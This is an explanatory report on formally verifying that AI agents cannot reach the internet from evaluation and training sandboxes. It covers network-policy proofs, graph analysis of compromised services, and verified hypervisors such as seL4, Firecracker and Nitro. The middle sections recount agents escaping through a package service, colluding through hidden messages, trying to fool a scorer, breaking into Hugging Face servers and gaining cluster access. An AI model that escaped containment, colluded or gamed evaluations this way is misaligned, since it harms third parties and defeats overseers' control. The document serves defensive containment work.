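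Network policies do not cover all traffic. The current edition of Kubernetes' *Network Policies* notes that a pod can always exchange traffic with the machine it runs on. That machine therefore belongs in $D$, and any program on it that forwards requests needs its own check. Agent Sandbox forbids containers from using the host machine's ports directly, because such connections would bypass the policies.

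Hawk has the cluster check every pod against a list of approved settings before accepting it. If a new version of Kubernetes adds a setting, the cluster rejects pods that use it until METR has reviewed the setting. METR's developers test these checks on sample pods, but because the checks are logical rules, a solver could try to prove that no accepted pod uses the host's network or gains extra privileges. Such a proof would support the assumption in Cilium's *Threat Model* that an attacker inside a pod has no elevated privileges or direct access to the host's files.

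These checks cover pods but not network policies. METR warns that a compromised runner (the program that controls a set of tests) could still change its own Cilium policies. Preventing this would require the cluster to check policy changes too, against a list the runner can't edit.

### Why domain names are harder to check than addresses

A solver can decide whether an address is in a range by comparing bits, but it can't work out which addresses belong to a domain name. If $N$ is the list of allowed names and $\mathrm{res}_t(n)$ is the set of addresses that name $n$ resolves to at time $t$, the permitted destinations are

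$$D_t = \bigcup_{n \in N} \mathrm{res}_t(n).$$

The configuration contains $N$ but not $\mathrm{res}_t$. The owner of a domain can point it at a different address at any time, including an address inside the evaluator's own network, so a proof based on the current addresses may be out of date within hours.

Many websites also share addresses, so a rule that allows one site's address may let agents reach others. On some of Hawk's networks, Cilium instead checks the site name that a program gives when it opens an encrypted connection, or the name in the request's header if the connection isn't encrypted. But the program in the sandbox supplies that name, so checking it doesn't confirm which server answers.

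Hawk's egress proxy makes it easier to prove that a sandbox is isolated. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, looks up each domain name itself, refuses private addresses, and checks the certificate of any server it contacts over an encrypted connection. A solver can determine whether the sandbox can reach anything except the proxy, because that question involves only fixed addresses. An evaluator has to test or verify the proxy's code separately to establish that it admits only the approved names.

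METR's restrictions make the second part simpler. At the strict setting, the allowlist accepts only exact names, not wildcards such as \*.example.com, which would also admit names that nobody has registered yet. This makes the list longer. For example, downloading a model through hf.co, Hugging Face's short address, requires two more host names.

An agent can still send data to an approved host. By default, Hawk's proxy allows only requests that retrieve information and have almost nothing in the body. It makes an exception that lets agents copy code from sites such as GitHub but not upload it. METR points out that the web address and headers of a permitted request can also carry data. The proxy logs requests, but the log can lose records, so an empty log doesn't prove that no data left the sandbox.

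Hawk's controls therefore differ in what supports them:

| Control | Basis today | What the settings alone could prove |
|---|---|---|
| No internet by default | Assumed, unless a person reads the final settings | No policy allows a destination off the list |
| Cilium's filtering | Assumed at launch | Nothing, because it depends on Cilium's code |
| Refusal of tasks that open egress at strict | Checked automatically as the run starts | The task can't add to the eval set's list |
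| Proxy for named hosts | Assumed, with an incomplete log | The sandbox can reach only the proxy |
| Limits on the provider's web tools | Optional | The restriction is switched on |
| Restrictions on pods | Tested on sample pods, then enforced on every pod | No accepted pod uses the host's network |

### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

On 31 August 2026, after the incidents in Irregular's environments, Anthropic published practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, cybersecurity tests must run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection is to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox. Testers must verify this configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic applies the same practices to its own tests.

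This is close to a specification, because it permits one destination and forbids the rest. The example environment would not meet it. Its gateway holds the API key outside the agents' containers, as the rules require, but its package mirror fetches software from public registries. An evaluator could fix this by copying the necessary packages into the sandbox beforehand and removing the mirror's internet access. The published rules don't cover web tools that run on the provider's servers, so a sandbox could meet the network requirement while its agent searched the web.

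The rules don't prescribe a method of verification. A solver's proof would qualify, but so might an engineer's reading of the settings.

Anthropic also asks testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before they start a run. The model first analyzes the configuration without acting, and then tries to escape. It has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds, and people supervise it closely. The sandbox has no internet access during this exercise and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends spending a long time on this search, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs.

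A rough calculation supports that advice. As with clean launch checks, $n$ independent failures to escape leave a possible success rate of up to about $3/n$. After 300 failures, a set of 5,000 runs could still contain around 50 escapes, and it would take more than 15,000 failures to bring that limit below one. The true number of escapes is probably lower, since a model told to escape is likely to try harder than one working on an ordinary task. But a more capable model would need new trials, whereas an egress proof doesn't depend on the model. The trials are still useful because they can uncover software flaws that a proof about settings can't.

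Testers must also tell the model what is in scope, and phrase limits as instructions rather than facts. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a route open, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false, as it did in Irregular's tests. A monitor must watch each run and end it if the model goes out of scope.

Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling. The monitors did find various misconfigurations that models had used, which Anthropic is still fixing. None led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. There may have been other misconfigurations, since transcripts are likely to reveal one only if a model used it. An egress proof could find only the misconfigurations that involved the network.

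AISI has also tightened its controls on internet access, as it reports in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### The Australian government's guidance

In November 2026, Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, published *Securing AI testing environments* for organisations that test agents that have access to tools, credentials or networks, or whose safeguards have been reduced. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

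Its key actions include testing emergency shutdown procedures and making sure that operators can isolate systems or stop a test. A proof about network settings can't replace these actions, because a shutdown also depends on people and software responding in time. An evaluator could test the shutdown procedure by giving a harmless agent a forbidden connection inside a closed network and measuring how long the shutdown takes.

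The agency also recommends *threat modelling*, working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. The threats identified can supply the specification for a proof, such as the rule that the package mirror refuses uploads. The agency advises using short-lived credentials, which limit the damage when the team has missed something, since stolen credentials soon stop working.

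### Whether an evaluator has published a proof

METR's descriptions of Hawk, AISI's description of its toolkit and Anthropic's partner rules don't mention a formal proof of egress isolation. An evaluator may still have published one elsewhere or may use one privately.

Hawk already has much of what such a proof needs. At the strict setting, the permitted hosts are listed in one place, the cluster stores its network policies in a form that software can read, and Hawk can refuse to start a run. METR would have to write a logical model of Cilium's rules and add a solver query that runs before the agents start. The first version could cover only sandboxes that are supposed to be offline. This would avoid the difficulties with domain names and still include the cybersecurity tests in which an open route is most dangerous.

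## OpenAI's Hugging Face incident: when a permitted service becomes the way out

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests in a sandbox where agents had no direct route to the internet. They could use the network only to install software packages through an internal service (OpenAI, 2026). The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face. In Irregular's tests someone had left a route open, but OpenAI's network settings may have been what the company intended.

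### How the agents got out

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model attacks software through a given weakness. The package service was JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI ran on its own machines so that sandboxes didn't have to contact public registries. It did the same job as the package mirror in the example environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that Artifactory had its own internet access for downloading packages.

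Agents had been misusing the service since May. According to OpenAI's technical report, some training tasks depended on files the agents couldn't reach, and agents began leaving notes for one another in the package service while looking for a way around this. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the service to get online, and an internal team noticed around that time. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used a different flaw to take control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

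The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI then removed the credential that its sandboxes had shared and blocked the vulnerable parts of the service. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day.

Between 10 and 13 July, they combined login credentials left exposed on the internet with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the company's servers and download four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

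Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

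Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages were among those 198.

### A correct proof that would not have helped

If OpenAI had checked the egress property before these tests, with the package service as the only member of $D$, the solver would probably have returned "unsatisfiable". On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the package service.

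The controls seem to have blocked what they were supposed to block, though one refused connection is only a single probe. Only OpenAI has reported it, since Wijk and colleagues did not set out to confirm the company's account. OpenAI also varied its network rules between workloads, and some workloads had limited web access through a separate cache.

The proof would have missed the escape because the analysis stops following a packet once it reaches a permitted destination, a member of $D$. The trusted base includes the assumption that the package service only hands out packages. The service's own internet link doesn't count as a violation because the service is not in $A$, the set of machines on which agents run commands.

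Network monitoring at the edge of the sandbox has the same weakness. The agents' connections to the package service were permitted, and so were the service's connections to the internet. A monitor would have had to distinguish ordinary package downloads from requests the agents had caused.

The agents were deliberately given access to a package service with its own internet link, and this was visible in the settings before any agent found a flaw. The Stack concluded from OpenAI's early disclosures that the sandboxes' design was not the problem, because the access was deliberate. That is a fair assessment of the sandboxes' network rules, but the decision to allow the access was also a design choice.

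### Assuming that a service has already failed

A stronger property does not assume that permitted services behave correctly. Let $V$ be the set of services that could fail, and let $H$ be those an agent has taken over. A graph has an arrow $u \to v$ wherever $u$ can send data to $v$. Agents and compromised services can send anything along their arrows. A service that still works properly passes data on only if that is its job, and the graph then needs an extra arrow.

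Let $R_H$ be the set of places that agents can reach when they control $H$. It is the smallest set that contains $A$ and satisfies

$$\bigl(u \in R_H \;\wedge\; u \in A \cup H \;\wedge\; u \to v\bigr) \;\Rightarrow\; v \in R_H.$$

The requirement is then

$$\forall H \subseteq V:\quad |H| \le k \;\Rightarrow\; \text{internet} \notin R_H.$$

The ordinary egress proof assumes $k = 0$, where every service works as intended. With $k = 1$, agents must not be able to reach the internet even if they control any one service.

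This check can be run without knowing about any flaw. OpenAI's agents used at least three flaws in the package service between May and July. OpenAI fixed the ones it knew about, but agents soon found another, and the path from the agents through the service to the internet remained. Because of that path alone, the sandbox would have failed a check with $k = 1$ in May.

A solver can check in one query whether the sandbox could reach the internet with up to $k$ services compromised. The engineer gives each service a variable for "compromised", allows at most $k$ of them to be true, and asks the solver for a path to the internet. A counterexample lists the compromised services and the path.

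A standard shortest-path program can also check this property more simply. Agents can use a path only if they control every service along it, so the property holds for $k$ exactly when every path from the agents to the internet passes through more than $k$ services. The program finds the smallest number of services on any such path without testing each combination of compromised services, such as the 190 possible pairs in an environment with 20 services.

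### The package mirror as a graph

In the example environment, the agents can contact the package mirror, the model gateway, the storage endpoint and the name resolver. The cloud provider runs the last two, so the evaluator can't redesign them. For now, we leave them in the trusted base, with the access policies and name filter from earlier still in place. We also assume that the mirror downloads only packages on a fixed list, so that the agents' requests never leave the mirror while it works properly.

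The mirror is in a subnet with a NAT route, which gives the path

$$\text{agents} \to \text{mirror} \to \text{internet}.$$

With $H = \varnothing$, agents can reach the mirror but nothing beyond it along this path. With $H = \{\text{mirror}\}$, they can reach the internet, so the check fails for $k = 1$. Configuring the firewall to let the mirror connect only to the public registries would help a little, but those registries are on the internet too. In one of Irregular's incidents, a model published a malicious package on such a registry.

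The engineer can fix this by separating the download from the test. Before the run, a machine in another virtual network downloads the packages and writes them to a disk. The engineer attaches a read-only copy of that disk to the mirror and moves the mirror to a subnet whose route table has only the local entry. The download machine and the mirror never have a network connection to each other.

If agents take over this mirror, they can reach the gateway, the storage endpoint and the resolver, all of which they could already reach. The mirror no longer leads to the internet, so this part of the graph passes. A malicious package could still come in on the disk, but its code would be as confined as the agents are. To keep the import one-way, the engineer should destroy the disk after the run instead of taking it back to the download machine.

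The change also makes monitoring easier. The original mirror legitimately contacted the internet all day, but the new one never needs to, so any attempt should stop the test.

The drawback is that the packages are fixed when the run starts. A task that needs a package missing from the disk may become impossible, and impossible tasks led OpenAI's agents to look for another way. Evaluators should therefore try to complete each task offline before giving it to an agent, or at least check that all the files named in the task are available.

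### What protection against two compromises costs

Some tests need packages that came out after the run began. The engineer could then let the mirror contact an import server every hour. The import server downloads the packages on its list from the internet, whatever the agents have asked the mirror for. The path becomes

$$\text{agents} \to \text{mirror} \to \text{import server} \to \text{internet}.$$

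If agents compromise only the mirror, they can contact the import server but can't make it do anything outside its job. This design passes for $k = 1$ and fails for $k = 2$, with $H = \{\text{mirror}, \text{import server}\}$ as the counterexample. With a second import server between the first and the internet, agents would have to compromise three services to get out.

| How the mirror gets its packages | Compromised services needed to reach the internet | Cost |
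|---|---|---|
| Directly from public registries | 1 | None beyond the mirror itself |
| From an import server, every hour | 2 | One more server to maintain; packages up to an hour old |
| Through two import servers in a row | 3 | Two more servers, with different software and credentials; longer delays |
| From a disk filled before the run | No path | No new packages during the run |

The software and credentials have to differ because one flaw might otherwise open every server. Suppose agents have a 5% chance of taking over the mirror during a set of tests, and the same chance of taking over an import server once they can reach it. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.25%. But if one in five of the ways into the mirror also works on the import server, the chance of both is at least 1%. Adding a second import server doesn't bring the chance of losing all three below 1% if those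 shared ways in work on it too.

Before July, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a single credential for the package service, so if one agent learned to abuse it, others could copy the method. An evaluator can account for this by grouping services that share software or credentials and counting the compromise of each group as one.

The disk is probably the best choice for most offline tests. It is cheaper than a chain of servers and protects against any number of compromised services on that side of the graph. The chain makes sense only if the test needs fresh packages.

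### The model's API

The model gateway is harder to deal with because the agents can't run without their model. Anthropic's rules for outside testers allow the API as the only outside connection, so even an environment that follows them has this path:

$$\text{agents} \to \text{gateway} \to \text{internet}.$$

The gateway in the example has a NAT route. If its own software restricts where requests can go, an agent that takes over the gateway can remove the restriction. A firewall outside the machine should instead enforce it by permitting only the API's addresses. A compromised gateway can then contact the API but not the rest of the internet. This works only if the API has a private connection or stable addresses that it doesn't share with other websites.

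The previous version also relied on the gateway to reject any request for web search on the provider's servers. An agent in control of the gateway could let such requests through and would have the API key, so the provider should disable web tools for that key on its own side. With both changes, the gateway passes for $k = 1$.

There is still the API itself. Forwarding requests is the gateway's job, so data from the agents reaches the API's servers even when the gateway works perfectly. The graph needs an extra arrow, which gives

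$$\text{agents} \to \text{API} \to \text{internet}.$$

This path contains one service, so the check fails with $H = \{\text{API}\}$, and adding more gateways wouldn't help. An outside tester doesn't control the API's servers. The tester can either put them in the trusted base and state that the proof depends on them, or ask the AI lab to serve the test from machines that have no internet access and are reachable only through a private connection.

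A lab that tests its own models can do this itself. The agents would then be close to the servers that hold the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, so those servers would need strong protection of their own. An outside evaluator probably can't do this, because labs don't usually hand over the weights of unreleased models.

AISI's Inspect avoids the gateway by calling the model from a controlling program outside the sandbox. This removes a network connection, but the program still reads whatever the agent's commands print, so the graph needs arrows for data as well as for connections. If the program has open internet access, as it does in METR's Hawk, a single flaw that lets this output take control of the program is enough for the agent to reach the internet.

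### OpenAI's rule that one compromise must not be enough

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a rule very similar to the property with $k = 1$. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company designed its new network controls so that compromising a single workload or supporting service doesn't by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI also requires stronger isolation for software that an attack could compromise while it processes a model's output, which would include a program like Inspect.

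The rule also mentions internal networks, which makes it broader than the property above. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters, which an evaluator would also want to prevent. To match the rule, the formula has to cover a set of protected places instead of just the internet.

The rule is less clear about what counts as one compromise. On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and later got through the package service. If the virtual machine counts as the first compromise, the package service was the second, and the rule gives no guarantee after two compromises. It would be safer to put the virtual machine in $A$ from the start and count only the services as compromises.

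OpenAI says the agents chained several unknown flaws in the package service, which amounts to several compromises if one counts flaws but only one if one counts services. A company that counted flaws could claim to follow the rule even though a single service stood between its agents and the internet. Counting services is stricter, and it is easier to check because nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a service has.

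The August announcement describes simulated attacks by OpenAI's own models as the way to test these boundaries. A solver could also check the rule against the routes, firewall rules and permissions each time someone changes them.

### Pauses and offline copies of the web

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused *reinforcement learning* (training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the largest planned runs were still on hold.

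TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of name lookups. OpenAI paused training again. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that the security upgrades the company had made since July were insufficient.

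By 23 October, OpenAI had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with no internet access during frontier training (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). OpenAI now trains the models on real web pages that it has saved and indexed, so they can still learn to search and browse (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*).

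This is the same design as the mirror filled from a disk. Content comes in before the agents start, and their requests go no further than the stored copy. It has a similar drawback, which is that the agents can't look up anything newer than the copy or use websites that need a live connection.

Even with the live web removed, the training systems still need connections for sending out performance measurements and logs and for checking identities. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's tests turned one of these connections into a way out. OpenAI says it has fixed the problem. In the graph, each of these services needs its own node, even if no task tells the agents to use it.

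OpenAI has also made it faster to stop a run. Under its August procedure, an alert was meant to go out within 30 minutes after monitoring detected concerning activity, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the run, so an agent could keep working for about an hour. By November, a training job stopped automatically if monitoring detected that the model had reached the internet, and a separate control could halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

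The automatic stop is probably the more useful of these changes, because nobody has to order it. But like any monitoring, it acts only after the model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presents containment as one of several layers of protection, along with alignment training and monitoring.

### Testing the boundary with AI models

OpenAI now continually uses its strongest models to attack its own containment. The company's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these tests found new paths to the internet, flaws in virtual machines, and hidden ways for isolated agents to communicate.

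Such tests can find paths that are missing from the graph. If the engineers had forgotten to include the connection for performance measurements, the solver would have returned "unsatisfiable" even though an agent could still get out.

A test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. OpenAI had "tested and validated" the sandbox that failed in July. Each more capable model also needs new tests, as with the escape trials that Anthropic asks of its testers. The proof for $k = 1$ already assumes that the agent has complete control of any one service. A better model can find more flaws in that service, but they wouldn't give it any more control, so the proof doesn't need repeating for a new model.

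But a better model might be able to take over two services where its predecessor managed one. A proof can't establish how likely that is, so the evaluator should use testing to help choose $k$. If the test models regularly get through two services in a row, security for $k = 1$ is not enough.

The two methods also work well together. When a test finds a new path, the engineers should, besides fixing the flaw, add the missing arrow to the graph, look for other services with the same kind of connection, and run the check again. In early July, OpenAI repaired the package service but left its internet link in place, which gave the agents another chance to use the same path.

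These results could form part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says AI developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears as models become more capable.

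The part about network containment can be more rigorous than the rest because it doesn't require predicting what a model will do. It could include the graph, the value of $k$, the solver's result, and the test results for each service in the trusted base. A reviewer who disagreed could then point to a missing arrow, or to two servers that the graph counts separately even though they share a password.

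## Proofs about the machine underneath: seL4, Firecracker and Amazon's Nitro

Proofs about networks and access policies assume that an agent stays inside its container or virtual machine. One of OpenAI's agents escaped its sandbox and took control of the virtual machine around it. The code that keeps an agent inside is the kernel or the *hypervisor*, the program that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines.

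### What the seL4 proofs say

seL4 is a *microkernel*, a kernel reduced to a few essentials such as running programs, dividing up memory and passing messages. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, describe two kinds of theorem about it, functional correctness and noninterference.

*Functional correctness* means that the program does only what its specification allows. For a starting state $s$ and a sequence of events $e$ (system calls, interrupts and ordinary instructions), let $\mathrm{exec}(s,e)$ be the set of states that can result. The theorem is

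$$\forall s, e:\quad \mathrm{exec}_{\text{code}}(s,e) \subseteq \mathrm{exec}_{\text{spec}}(s,e).$$

This rules out whole classes of programming error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, because the specification contains no such behaviour. The proof took about 25 person-years for 8,830 lines of C code, or roughly 350 lines per person-year. The Linux kernel, which most containers depend on, has well over ten million lines. At the same rate, a proof for it would take more than 28,000 person-years.

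A kernel that matches its specification can still leak data if the specification permits it. *Noninterference* is the property that rules out such leaks. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains it with a machine that has one public and one private register (a slot that holds a number). Two copies of the machine both have 0 in the public register, but one has 0 in the private register and the other has 1. An observer who sees only public registers can't tell them apart. If both copies then run a program that sets the public register to 1 when the private one holds 1, their public registers will differ, and the observer can work out the private value.

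Write $s \sim_o t$ if the states $s$ and $t$ look the same to observer $o$. Noninterference requires that every step keeps them looking the same:

$$s \sim_o t \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{step}(s) \sim_o \mathrm{step}(t).$$

seL4 groups programs into partitions, and a policy specifies which partition may send information to which. The condition therefore needs an exception for permitted flows. If $r$ is the partition now running, then in simplified form

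$$\bigl(s \sim_o t\bigr) \wedge \bigl(r \text{ may send to } o \Rightarrow s \sim_r t\bigr) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{step}(s) \sim_o \mathrm{step}(t).$$

Nothing in $r$'s private memory can affect what $o$ observes unless $r$ is allowed to send to $o$, in which case $r$ can pass on any information it has.

An evaluator could use this to keep an agent offline by putting the network software in its own partition and giving the agent's partition no permission to send to it, directly or through another partition. The theorem would then cover indirect routes as well as messages. For example, Murray and colleagues found that deleting an access right in one partition could visibly affect another, so they excluded configurations that allow this. But the agent still has to communicate with its model, and noninterference doesn't restrict what the agent sends over a permitted channel.

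The threat model suits capable agents because it assumes that every program on the machine is malicious, works with the others, and knows the configuration and the kernel's code.

### What seL4 leaves out

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the theorems to apply. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts. About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct, and the kernel must manage the processor's caches properly. The original proof also assumed a correct compiler, but on some processors an automatic tool now checks the compiled program against the C code.

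*Direct memory access* (DMA) lets a device, such as a network card or graphics processor (GPU), read and write memory without going through the processor. A device that misused it could overwrite the kernel, so the proofs also assume that no device with DMA is present or that its driver, the software that controls it, has been proved correct too. Modern computers have a component called an IOMMU that limits which memory a device can access, but seL4's *Verified Configurations* states that none of the verified versions accounts for it.

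The project's record suggests that these assumptions matter. seL4's developers report no functional correctness defects in the verified code since 2009, but they report small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. They also found defects in versions without a proof, such as those for multicore machines and virtual machines on Intel-type processors. The comparison is imperfect because multicore code is harder to write, but general carelessness can't explain the difference, since the same project produced both kinds of code.

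Unfortunately, many evaluators use multicore machines and virtual machines on Intel-type processors. One version of seL4 with the full set of proofs runs on the Sabre Lite, a small 32-bit Arm board, and does not support virtual machines. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes the multicore proof as work in progress.

### What Amazon checks in Firecracker

Firecracker is an open-source program that creates small virtual machines for AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running customers' code on demand. Its engineers check parts of it with Kani, a verification tool for Rust programs. An engineer writes a *harness*, which resembles an ordinary test except that its inputs are unknowns instead of specific values. Kani turns the harness and the code it calls into a formula, then uses a solver to search for inputs that break a stated rule.

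Loops make this difficult, because a formula has to have a fixed length. Kani can copy the body of a loop $k$ times and check whether

$$P_k \wedge \neg\varphi$$

is satisfiable, where $P_k$ describes the copied program and $\varphi$ is the rule. This is a *bounded* check. Kani also verifies that $k$ copies were enough, and reports a failure if the loop could run longer.

*Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Firecracker, a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 64-bit numbers, its loop runs at most 93 times, so checking 94 copies of the loop body would cover every input, but the solver didn't finish within an hour. The alternative is a *loop contract*, a condition that is true at the start and that every pass through the loop preserves. The solver then needs to check only one general pass, which took 0.54 seconds. But it couldn't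 handle the natural claim that the result divides both numbers, so the function's contract states only that the result is positive, which is less than a reader might assume from the word "verified".

Kani's developers (2023) describe checks on two components, one of which limits how much data each virtual machine can transfer. The limiter gives a machine tokens as time passes, and each token permits one byte. Suppose it grants 2 tokens every 3 nanoseconds. After 11 nanoseconds the machine is due $11 \times 2/3 \approx 7.3$ tokens, which the program rounded down to 7. It then recorded the time those 7 tokens take, 10.5 nanoseconds, as 10, so the missing half-nanosecond counted again toward later tokens. In some cases this let a machine exceed its limit by up to 0.01%. The engineers had earlier written a proof by hand that the limiter kept accurate time, but that proof also contained a rounding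 mistake. Kani found the error when the engineers turned the claim into a harness.

The other component matters more for containment. Firecracker and the virtual machine exchange requests through a queue in shared memory, and a hostile program inside the machine can write anything there. The harness therefore treats the memory's contents as unknown, but it keeps the queue's position fixed because making every address unknown would have made the formula too large. Through these checks, the engineers found and fixed a bug that let a virtual machine crash Firecracker at start-up.

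Firecracker had 27 Kani harnesses in 2023 and 34 by 2026, and Amazon runs them on every change to the code. Each harness checks a particular piece of code, and together they don't prove that a program can't escape from a Firecracker virtual machine. Kani also can't analyze code that runs in parallel. An engineer can accidentally make a harness meaningless by adding an assumption that no input satisfies, because every rule then passes without any input being checked.

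In April 2026, AWS disclosed a flaw that Anthropic had reported in an optional part of Firecracker that handles communication with devices. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), someone with full control of a virtual machine could have crashed Firecracker or, under further conditions, possibly run code on the host. The default settings were safe, no AWS service was affected, and a corrected version is available. An evaluator using that option would have had an unsafe boundary even though the harnesses ran on every change.

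Firecracker also depends on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, and the harnesses don't cover KVM. Columbia Engineering (2021) announced a mathematical proof of security for SeKVM, a version of KVM that its researchers had developed. The proof doesn't apply when an evaluator runs Firecracker on ordinary Linux, because the KVM code there is different.

### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

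Amazon has gone further with the Nitro Hypervisor, which runs beneath its rented virtual machines. The hypervisor used to isolate those machines from one another and also handle device drivers and business logic, which made it too complicated to verify easily. Amazon moved the isolation into a small component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, and removed direct access to customers' data from the rest of the hypervisor. The hypervisor still determines which machines to create and when to run them, but it must call the engine to carry out any operation that touches a machine's memory or state.

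Amazon proved its theorems in Isabelle/HOL, a *proof assistant*, which is a program that checks every logical step of a proof that people have written with its help. The model and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025, when Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced them, to about 330,000 by the following summer. They establish that:

- the engine's operations behave as specified, always finish, and cause no memory errors or crashes
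- a virtual machine's private data stays hidden from others, apart from permitted flows
- operations on one virtual machine don't alter another's private data

Amazon Science gives a simple example of what "as specified" involves. A virtual processor requests that the engine switch it on, even though it must already be on to make the request. The specification requires the engine to return a particular error code and leave everything else in the system unchanged. Requiring everything else to stay unchanged is important for isolation because it rules out side effects that nobody thought to list.

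The proofs don't yet cover the whole engine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report that the proofs cover the operations for managing virtual machines and their power, various utility operations, and some of the handling of failed memory accesses. The team plans to add the management of devices on PCI, the standard connection for GPUs and network cards, and the virtual controller that delivers interrupts. It used other tools to prove separately that the locks coordinating the engine's parallel work are correct. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, adds that the proofs assume the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct.

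Saidi calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, although Columbia had described SeKVM in similar terms five years earlier. Amazon Science makes the narrower claim that Nitro is the first such hypervisor to run in a commercial cloud, which doesn't conflict with Columbia's. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs. Until they do, customers have to rely on Amazon's account of what has been proved.

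The engine runs only on machines with Amazon's Graviton5 processor, where it is always on. Evaluators who rent machines with Intel or AMD processors don't get this protection. If they switch, some tasks may not work, because Graviton5 is an Arm processor and can't directly run programs compiled for Intel or AMD processors.

Even on Graviton5, the theorems are about keeping virtual machines apart, and sending a packet to the internet doesn't violate them, so an evaluator still needs the egress proof. Amazon's networking runs on separate hardware, and none of the listed properties covers whether that hardware enforces a customer's firewall rules.

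The proofs show that the rest of the hypervisor can't bypass the engine's verified operations to reach another customer's data, but they don't rule out an agent taking it over. This is a gap for egress, because the hypervisor is outside $A$.

### How much of an evaluator's software has a proof

The boundary that most needs a proof is often the one between containers. The UK AI Security Institute's Docker and Kubernetes plugins put agents in containers. Several containers on one rented machine normally share a Linux kernel, and Amazon's proofs treat that machine as a single unit. An agent that took over the kernel could control all the other containers sharing it without violating any of Nitro's theorems.

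| Layer | What has a proof or check |
|---|---|
| Containers on a shared Linux kernel | No proof of the kernel as a whole |
| Firecracker | Checks of selected components |
| KVM | SeKVM has a proof; the ordinary version does not |
| Nitro on Graviton5 | Core operations for isolating virtual machines |
| Nitro on other processors | Not covered by the Isolation Engine |
| GPUs and their drivers | Nothing in the seL4, Firecracker or Nitro proofs |
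| Inspect and Hawk | No proof mentioned in their developers' descriptions |

Most tests don't need a GPU inside the sandbox, since the model runs elsewhere. Tests of AI research skills may, because the agent has to train models of its own. A GPU adds a large driver and a device that can access memory directly. seL4's proofs exclude such devices unless someone verifies the driver, and Nitro's proofs don't yet cover them. Agents in such tests should therefore have a physical machine to themselves if possible, so that a flaw in the driver doesn't expose anyone else's work.

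For other tests, the best-supported option is to give each agent its own Graviton5 virtual machine. The institute's tools already include a plugin for AWS's virtual machines, so evaluators wouldn't have to write one.

Some systems add another barrier, such as gVisor, which runs a program in a sandbox on top of the host's kernel. *Rethinking the confidential cloud through a unified low-level abstraction for composable isolation* (2025) objects that each extra mechanism enlarges the trusted base. This is a good objection when the mechanisms guard against different attacks, because then all of them have to work. But if an agent has to get through every barrier in turn, as with a chain of import servers, an extra one is usually worth having even if it hasn't been formally verified.

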